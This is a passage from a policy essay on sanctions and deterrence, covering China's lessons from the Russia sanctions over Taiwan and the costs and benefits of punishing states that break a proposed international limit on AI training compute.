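Russia gave Beijing some grounds for the second lesson. Before the invasion, Putin's economic officials reportedly gave him forecasts that turned out worse than what the Russian economy went through. DiPippo, in *Bearing the Brunt*, finds that the sanctions did less damage than many people had predicted, partly because Russia went on exporting energy. In late 2023 the Russian government planned to cut its budget deficit from 2 per cent of GDP to 0.8 per cent the next year, according to *Toward a Strategic Art for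 Sanctions*. (That was a wartime government's plan and not a result.)

But Russia had advantages that China could not expect. It sells oil and gas that other countries badly want, and it had China as a customer and supplier. China's factories depend on customers in rich countries, and no other economy is large enough to support China as China supported Russia. The lesson that sanctions are survivable may therefore apply less well to China.

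The third lesson rests on how much larger China's economy is than Russia's. In 2021, by DiPippo's figures, China's GDP was roughly ten times Russia's, its banks had more than 30 times the assets, and it had received more than six times as much foreign investment. The gap was smaller in EU imports, with China supplying about 22 per cent of the bloc's imported goods that year and Russia about 7.5 per cent. But most of what the EU bought from Russia was fuel, which it either exempted from sanctions or gave itself months to replace.

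To see how the lessons combine, suppose that China would lose 100 from Western sanctions and that before 2022 it put the chance of them at 0.4, so its expected loss was 40. Suppose also that the Russian case raises that chance to only 0.5, because sanctioning China would be much more expensive than sanctioning Russia, and that China learns enough about adapting to reduce its loss from sanctions to 75. Its expected loss is now 37.5, slightly lower than before 2022.

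The sanctions could still be useful as a signal. If the West had done nothing about the invasion, China might have cut its estimate to 0.2 and learned nothing about adapting, so its expected loss would have been 20. On these invented numbers, the sanctions left deterrence a little weaker than it had been in 2021, but much stronger than doing nothing would have. Officials who spoke about the signal in 2022 were mostly comparing the sanctions with doing nothing, while critics who say that China has learned to cope are comparing deterrence after the sanctions with deterrence in 2021.

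### What it would cost to sanction China

The Atlantic Council (2023) and the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that severe G7 sanctions in a Taiwan crisis could disrupt more than $3 trillion in trade and financial flows. Magnier, in the South China Morning Post, called this a toll on the world economy nearly equal to Britain's annual output. The comparison is misleading because the $3 trillion is the value of business at risk, not lost output. Where companies found other buyers or suppliers, the loss would be smaller than the trade affected, as with Chinese imports in 1994. The estimate gives an idea of the scale, but the cost to the senders could be well below $3 trillion, or above it if the disruption spread.

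A war over Taiwan would do economic damage even without sanctions. Rhodium Group estimated that a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before any international response. *Preventing war in East Asia* (Teer, 2024) cites a Bloomberg estimate of $10 trillion for a war. These figures overlap and measure different things, so we cannot subtract one from another to find the cost of the sanctions.

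Wartime losses affect the credibility of sanctions because the sender's cost should include only what sanctions add to the damage from the fighting. If a war had stopped most shipping and cut off the world's main supply of advanced chips, a trade ban would cost the West much less than in peacetime, so the threat to impose one would be easier to believe. But the ban would also take less from China, and DiPippo and Blanchette think sanctions might be of secondary importance by then.

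The opposite problem arises if China does something smaller, such as quietly inspecting ships bound for Taiwan. The world economy would still be working, so the senders would bear the full economic losses from any severe sanctions. Some allies would call the sanctions premature or blame Washington for the crisis. DiPippo and Blanchette therefore distinguish *general* deterrence, the standing expectation of sanctions in normal times, from *immediate* deterrence, the attempt to stop an attack once a crisis has begun. They think sanctions can contribute to general deterrence but will rarely achieve immediate deterrence. To achieve it, the senders would have to act earlier and more harshly than Beijing expected, when their own businesses and voters would most want them to wait.

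China can further increase the harm to countries that impose sanctions by retaliating. Rhodium Group's *Retaliation and Resilience*, a joint report with the Atlantic Council, concludes that measures by each side against the other would do heavy damage to both. The South China Morning Post quotes the report's comparison with nuclear strategy, in which a country deters an attack by being able to strike back. DiPippo and Blanchette add that Beijing tries to keep foreign companies dependent on China as a deterrent. In November 2025, the RAND study *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* (Shatz, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) still called the timing, effectiveness and desirability of economic measures uncertain.

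### How the West treated China itself

By late 2026 China had better evidence than the Russian case, because it had seen how Western governments responded to its own support for Russia. Despite Sherman's warning, China bought Russian oil and supplied Russia with goods from microelectronics to washing machines, as Kantchev and Wei report. Western governments sanctioned individual Chinese companies but imposed nothing close to the sanctions on Russia.

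The United States treated buyers of Russian oil unequally. In August 2025 Donald Trump put an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. He put no such tariff on China, which bought more. He removed India's in February 2026, saying that it had promised to stop. In October 2025 Washington sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, which made the trade riskier for Chinese buyers as well. But officials in Beijing could still infer from the tariffs that China's size protects it.

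In November 2025 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said the EU had limited means of pressing China over Ukraine because China could damage EU members in return, according to *EU's ability to pressure China over Ukraine is limited* (2025), a report by the Russian state agency TASS. The EU's 21st package of sanctions on Russia listed 14 companies from China and Hong Kong, and a day later China put 14 European entities on its export control list. OSW, a Polish research institute, calls the speed and intensity of this response unprecedented. China had previously answered such packages with narrow steps, such as restrictions on two Lithuanian banks. It now seems to be building its own reputation for retaliation.

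The public threats over Taiwan have become quieter too. At the end of December 2025, China held its largest military exercises around the island to date, according to *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*. The EU's response, the EEAS's *Spokesperson statement on China's military exercise around Taiwan* (2025), called for restraint and opposed any change to the status quo by force, but did not mention sanctions. The EU missed a chance to repeat what Toledo had promised in 2022, though it did not retreat from that promise, which concerned an invasion rather than an exercise.

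### Why the absence of an invasion proves little

China has not invaded Taiwan since 2022, but it had not invaded in the seven decades before that either. Suppose the chance of an invasion was 2 per cent a year without the sanctions on Russia and 1 per cent with them. The chance of four and a half years without an invasion would then be about 91 per cent without the sanctions and 96 per cent with them. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the sanctions had halved the risk or had no effect should now be 51 per cent confident that they halved it.

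Even if Beijing became more cautious, the sanctions might not be the reason. In February 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, said that Xi and his generals doubted whether they could take Taiwan, and that Russia's experience in Ukraine had probably reinforced those doubts. He was talking about the difficulty of winning, not the loss of trade. CFR's *Ukraine War, China, and Taiwan* argues that Xi must fear both, since his army is untried and a defeat could threaten his hold on power, but that he might just decide to attack faster and harder. Rudd, in *China's Lessons from Russia's War*, rejects two quick conclusions that Western commentators drew in 2022, that the war had emboldened China or that it had put China off for good.

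China's preparations suggest that Beijing takes the risk of sanctions seriously, which is part of what the senders wanted. But they don't show whether China has been deterred from invading Taiwan, because a government would prepare for sanctions whether it had decided to invade or had decided not to but feared being sanctioned anyway.

Better evidence would link a change in China's expectations to the losses the West accepted. The best evidence would be internal Chinese assessments from before and after February 2022 in which officials raised their estimate of the chance of sanctions *because* Europe had accepted higher energy costs. If the later assessments covered only frozen reserves and payment systems, China would have learned what sanctions can do but not how willing the West is to bear losses from imposing them. Outsiders could also watch whether China prepares specifically for European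 sanctions, which Demarais thinks it has not expected, and compare its smaller moves against Taiwan over time. If China held back when Western governments accepted new losses over Russia and pressed harder when they made exceptions, that would suggest it was responding to their resolve, provided that nothing else, such as American arms deliveries or Taiwanese elections, explained the timing.

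## Whether punishing one violation of an AI agreement would pay

No agreement between states yet limits how far they may take AI. The closest thing in late 2026 is a dialogue between the United States and China about advanced AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on it in September, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments commit to exchanging views on risks and benefits and to opening a channel for warning each other about incidents. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according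 to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

That month Trump and Xi also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said during the same trip that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the dialogue to produce a way of reporting incidents, not joint rules. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A state could ignore all these arrangements without breaking any limit on what it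 trains.

### What a draft treaty says about sanctions

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) described what a binding limit might look like. They work for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do so safely.

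Their draft limits training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, they use. Members would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would monitor every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for monitoring advanced hardware.

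The MIRI draft says little about sanctions. A member that suspects another of cheating asks for an explanation, and the suspected member has five days to give one. If that doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, decides whether there was a violation. The council can then demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Except in emergencies, members are supposed to try sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans before using force.

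Even when sanctions are called for, each member can leave others to bear the loss of imposing them. The council also acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft requires a state that takes Protective Actions to announce what would end them, but it has no such requirement for sanctions and does not specify how severe they should be. Scher and colleagues do not claim that sanctions always work, and they mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept working on its weapons despite the penalties that followed.

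Suppose governments adopted the core of this proposal, a limit on large training runs and inspectors to watch the chips. A state would break the agreement by training a model above the limit or by letting a company do it.

### Who could break the limit

The number of possible violators depends on where governments set the limit. Dozens of governments could afford to break a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s running at half their top speed could perform that many in a little over three weeks, and they would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price. The world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

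If the limit were a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would need 100,000 H100s for almost eight months. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If the same shares apply to the world total, all other countries together have the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, enough for at most 30 clusters of the necessary size. Because the chips are unevenly spread, probably fewer than ten of these countries could exceed the limit. As of May 2025, even rich countries such as Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in AI computing, according to Epoch AI.

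A government doesn't necessarily control the chips on its territory. Five American companies own an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so a host government might have to seize a cluster before using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many of these systems remotely, so a foreign company could also break the limit in a country whose government knew nothing about it.

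More countries are likely to become able to violate an agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and dozens of countries could train it. This would be true even if each country's share of the world's chips stayed much the same, as Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* roughly projects. It puts China's share in 2031 at around 15 per cent, Europe's at 5, and that of all other countries except the United States at 11.

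Open models would lengthen the list further. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so a state could start from one that is only slightly behind the best and continue training it. The MIRI draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on extra training for models that existed before the agreement, but a hundred H100s could reach that in just over three weeks. Small models are also improving. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which is nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4, does about as well on several benchmarks because its developers chose and cleaned their training data carefully.

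If cheaper training will soon let more states break the limit, punishing the first violator is worth more, since the punishment might influence many later decisions. But cheaper training also makes a violation more tempting and easier to hide. A sender that waits until dozens of states could break the limit will have more states to influence but less chance of catching a violator.

### The chain-store model with few opportunities

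In the chain-store model, a reputation for toughness deters violations because many states have yet to decide whether to violate. An AI agreement might involve only a few such decisions. As before, *p* is the probability onlookers assign to the sender being tough, and *b* is a violator's gain divided by the loss the sanction would impose on it. If *n* decisions remain and nobody has violated yet, the next state to decide expects punishment with probability *p*/*b*ⁿ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1. It complies if that probability is above *b*.

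| Opportunities left, including this one | Chance of punishment if *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5 | What the state does | Lowest *p* that deters if *b* = 0.5 | Lowest *p* that deters if *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | Complies | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Violates | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Violates | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.1 | Violates | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Deterrence fails for the last three states, as it did in the earlier example with twenty. If an agreement had only three possible violators, deterrence would fail from the start.

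In the model, a weak sender loses 1 by punishing a state that violates anyway. With five opportunities left, it also secures one later case of compliance, worth *a*. With four, three or two left, the later compliance it can expect is worth exactly 1, so it breaks even. At the last opportunity, it gets nothing in return. Reputation is therefore a poor reason to punish violations of an agreement with so few possible violators, unless *p* is already well above 0.1.

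Onlookers learn more from a punishment when few opportunities remain. With three left, a weak sender punishes only one time in three, so a punishment raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.25.

Even a small number of states can have many opportunities to violate an agreement. If three states could each attempt a forbidden training run once a year, they would have twelve opportunities in four years. Kreps and Wilson found that one violator with repeated chances produces the same result as a series of different violators, as long as the sender knows what that violator stands to gain. But the sender will often not know how much a large state wants the forbidden model, and the two may then enter a long contest in which each tries to protect its reputation.

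A higher *p* could also make up for a short list, as the right-hand columns show. If a state believes there is a 30 per cent chance (*p*) that the sender is tough, and *b* is 0.5, the threat works with only two opportunities left. Passing a law that requires sanctions, as the United States did for nuclear weapons, might raise *p* that far before anyone breaks the agreement.

### Violations that punishment cannot deter

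If a state expects to gain more from a violation than it would lose from the sanction, *b* is above 1, and it goes ahead even if it is certain it will be punished. A government might expect a forbidden AI model to be worth $3 trillion in military and economic power. A sanction that costs it $1 trillion would then not stop it, whatever the sender did to earlier violators. The violations that would harm other states most may also look most valuable to the violator, so Δ*p* could be close to zero where *h*, the harm from a violation, is largest.

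One violation might also be decisive. Scher and colleagues write that nobody anywhere can be allowed to create superintelligence even once. If they are right, punishing a state that has done it would be pointless as an example, because nobody would have a later chance to act on the lesson. A sanction could then help only by cutting off chips, power equipment or money to stop the project before it finished, rather than by building a reputation.

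This is a good argument for a low limit. A state that trains a model at 10²⁵ FLOP has exceeded the MIRI draft's limit tenfold but may not have built anything dangerous, so the other members can still punish it and expect onlookers to learn from that. But the draft tells members to assume that anyone who trains above the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If every violation brings the harshest penalty, a state that has crossed the limit has little reason to stop there. Members would do better to announce penalties that rise with the size of the run, which the draft's requirement of proportionate action allows.

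Another problem is that states can't punish violations they don't detect. Let *m* be the chance of detecting a violation. A state complies only if *m* times the chance of punishment after detection is above *b*. With the numbers in the table, *m* must be above 0.625 when four opportunities are left, and even perfect detection would not be enough when three are left.

Smugglers have evaded chip controls before. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, in breach of American export rules. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. Its evidence on resale includes interviews, sale contracts and photographs of the chips in China. It also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The estimate is very uncertain,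 but even 290,000 H100-equivalents could complete a dozen runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day. Inspectors under an agreement would have far more access than American customs officers do, though they would first have to find the chips that traders had already hidden.

Better detection can also produce false accusations. Suppose inspectors catch 70 per cent of violations and the sender punishes 80 per cent of the violators caught, so a violator faces a 56 per cent chance of punishment. If a complying state faces a 10 per cent chance of being punished by mistake, violating adds only 46 percentage points to its risk. That is too little to deter a state with a *b* of 0.5, which the same threat would deter if there were no false accusations.

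### The break-even harm

The chain-store model assumes that governments reason perfectly. A simpler approach is to guess how much a punishment would change later decisions, then work out whether it would be worthwhile.

Suppose there will be three more opportunities to violate the agreement, and punishing now makes a violation ten percentage points less likely each time. The sanction then prevents 0.3 violations on average, so it is worthwhile only if one violation does more than 3.3 times as much harm as the sanction does to the sender. Ten points is probably too high, judging by how little a single decision changed a sender's record in Kleinberg's data.

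Suppose also that one violation would in fact do five times as much harm as the sanction does to the sender. Punishing the violation is then worthwhile in the basic example, but changing one assumption can reverse that result.

| Change to the example | Break-even harm, as a multiple of sender cost | Does punishing pay? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.3 | Yes |
| Each later violation becomes 5 points less likely instead of 10 | 6.7 | No |
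| Only one later opportunity | 10 | No |
| Half of the later violators are sure they can hide | 6.7 | No |
| Lost trust raises the sender cost by 60 per cent | 5.3 | No |
| The agreement has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing each year, with one opportunity a year | 5.1 | No |
| The sanction also prevents harm worth 60 per cent of its cost by constraining the violator | 1.3 | Yes |
| Twelve later opportunities | 0.8 | Yes |

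The last row shows the case for early enforcement. If falling training costs turn three later opportunities to violate the agreement into twelve, the sanction is worth imposing even when a violation does slightly less harm than the sanction. But this assumes that a state deciding twelve years from now would still care about today's punishment. If the opportunities came once a year and the effect faded by a tenth of its original size each year, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed for military disputes, a violation would have to do 1.8 times as much harm as the sanction, instead of 0.8 times, for the sanction to be worth imposing.

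Limiting a violator's capabilities can matter as much as building a reputation for punishing violations. Training AI systems requires scarce chips, so a sanction that takes some of them away may delay the next violation.

The calculation looks very different for a small state, a central supplier of chips and a major power. The figures below are invented, and the cost is the total over the life of the sanction.

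| | Small state | Central chip supplier | Major power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender cost | $1 billion | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| Later opportunities influenced | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fall in the chance of each violation | 5 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Violations prevented | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Break-even harm per violation | $3.3 billion | $375 billion | $2 trillion |

### A small state

The main reason to punish a small state is that the sender loses little trade by doing so. A forbidden model trained in a small country could also spread as easily as one trained in a large country. Most small states import their chips and rent much of their computing power from foreign companies, so the sanction can hurt them badly and *b* is likely to be low. Sparing the violator would also damage the sender's reputation, because the sender could not use high costs as an excuse.

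The main argument against punishing a small violator is that it does little to deter large states, which have most of the chips. It may also do little to deter other small states if they already expected punishment. If punishment made each violation only one percentage point less likely, instead of five, the break-even harm would rise from $3.3 billion to about $17 billion.

The small state might not be the violator. If a foreign company had rented the chips, punishing the host could just send that company to another country. The US Commerce Department began to address a version of this problem on 16 November 2026, when it tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times. An agreement would need a similar rule that covers users as well as hosts, or members might keep punishing countries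 that had little to do with the violation.

As a technical alternative, Scher and colleagues mention that manufacturers could build AI chips with locks that stop them working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. The other members could then switch off a violator's chips with almost no harm to themselves, so nobody would need to wonder whether they would accept harm to enforce the agreement. But these locks are not yet mature, and they would not affect chips already sold without them.

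Punishing a small state would probably be worth the cost as long as the evidence was good and the government itself was responsible. A loss of $3.3 billion, or even $17 billion, is small if the limit protects people from anything like the dangers its supporters describe.

### A central supplier of chips

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. If the government hosting such a company broke the agreement, a trade ban would hurt the sender immediately. The supplier could also retaliate by withholding chips the sender needs for phones, cars, hospitals and AI.

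The best reason to punish a supplier anyway is that it can do more damage than an ordinary violator. Besides training a forbidden model itself, it could sell untracked chips to other states and so create several new violators. If each untracked sale led to two forbidden runs, deterring a sale would prevent twice the harm, and the break-even harm per run would fall from $375 billion to about $188 billion. Part of the usual cost might also not count as a loss, because members of an agreement that limits AI would presumably mind a temporary drop in the supply of AI chips less than other countries would.

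The sender would be tempted to exempt chips from the sanction to protect itself. Suppose the violation is worth $40 billion to the supplier and a full trade ban would cost the supplier $200 billion. Then *b* is 0.2, and with *p* at 0.1 the threat works even if only two opportunities remain. A ban that exempts chips would cost the supplier just $50 billion, which raises *b* to 0.8. With the same *p*, the threat then works only if at least 11 opportunities remain. Onlookers might well find the full ban harder to believe because it would hurt the sender so much. But even if they put the chance of a tough sender at 0.02 for the full ban, three opportunities would be enough. Exempting chips would therefore save the sender money if it imposed the sanction, but would also make a violation that calls for the sanction more likely.

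Sanctions would also hurt the members unequally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States. If the two ran an agreement by consensus, the more exposed country could refuse to support a sanction that the other could survive. They would disagree more if Taiwan were the violator, because China claims the island and might welcome measures that the United States would see as a step towards losing it.

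A full ban on a central supplier is therefore more useful as a threat than as a punishment. The ban would do the supplier enormous harm, so the threat could deter violations even if onlookers thought the sender was unlikely to carry it out. Once deterrence had failed, the sender would have to decide whether to lose $150 billion to prevent less than half a violation. For most violations, it should probably look for a narrower sanction, such as cutting off the machines or materials the supplier needs for its newest chips.

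### A major power

A violation by China or the United States would be the hardest to punish. The two have most of the world's AI computing power and the strongest reasons to want more capable models.

If China were the violator, the United States would have less left to threaten because it already restricts chip sales, and a sanction already in place cannot punish a new violation. According to The Straits Times, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy in November 2026 was the H200, and only with a licence. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own supply. The United States could make the controls useful to an agreement by relaxing them when China joined and restoring them if China broke the limit. China would then have something to lose, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI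 computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But China would have to believe that the United States would keep the controls relaxed as long as China complied.

If the United States violated the agreement, China would be the obvious enforcer, but a weak one. It has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, and a conflict over chips would probably hurt China more. Other members could help, but many of them depend on American companies for computing power. If the United States, which has 72 per cent of the chips, could expect to escape punishment, every other member would have a reason to doubt the rest of the agreement's rules.

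The reputational argument is also weaker when the violator is a major AI power, because few other states would learn from the punishment. Punishing a small state can deter other small states, but there are only two major AI powers, so if one punishes the other, there is no third to deter. Smaller states mostly expected to be punished already. The benefit would have to come mainly from deterring the violator from doing it again, and from deterring the few mid-sized states that had hoped to be treated as leniently as a major power.

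There is still a serious case for punishing. A sanction that costs $600 billion breaks even if a violation does $2 trillion of harm, and people who fear human extinction think the harm could be far greater. If it were $20 trillion, the sanction would pay for itself by making each of three later violations just one percentage point less likely. At that level of harm, the sender hardly needs to know the size of the effect, as long as it is sure that punishing makes violations less likely rather than more.

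A major power that lost hundreds of billions of dollars might leave the agreement, which the MIRI draft would allow with a year's notice. Suppose the sanction creates a 20 per cent chance that the violator leaves, and that leaving leads to two additional violations. On average, the sanction then causes 0.4 violations and prevents 0.3. No amount of harm per violation can justify it, because more harm per violation also means more net harm from the sanction.

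Leaving the violation unpunished could also destroy the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country withdraws and races to superintelligence, others might follow, and the same could happen if a country stays in and openly cheats. Suppose that, without a sanction, the other power has a 30 per cent chance of giving up on the limit, again leading to two more violations. Punishing then prevents these 0.6 expected violations as well as the original 0.3, but causes 0.4, so it prevents 0.5 overall. The break-even harm falls from $2 trillion to $1.2 trillion.

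So with a major power, the answer depends more on which of the two powers is closer to leaving the agreement than on what onlookers think of the sender's resolve. A smaller sanction might keep both powers in the agreement. If it cost the sender $50 billion and made each of three later violations four percentage points less likely, it would break even if each violation did about $420 billion of harm, and the violator would have less reason to leave. It would work best against a first, modest breach of the limit, when the forbidden model is not yet worth more to the violator than the trade it would lose.
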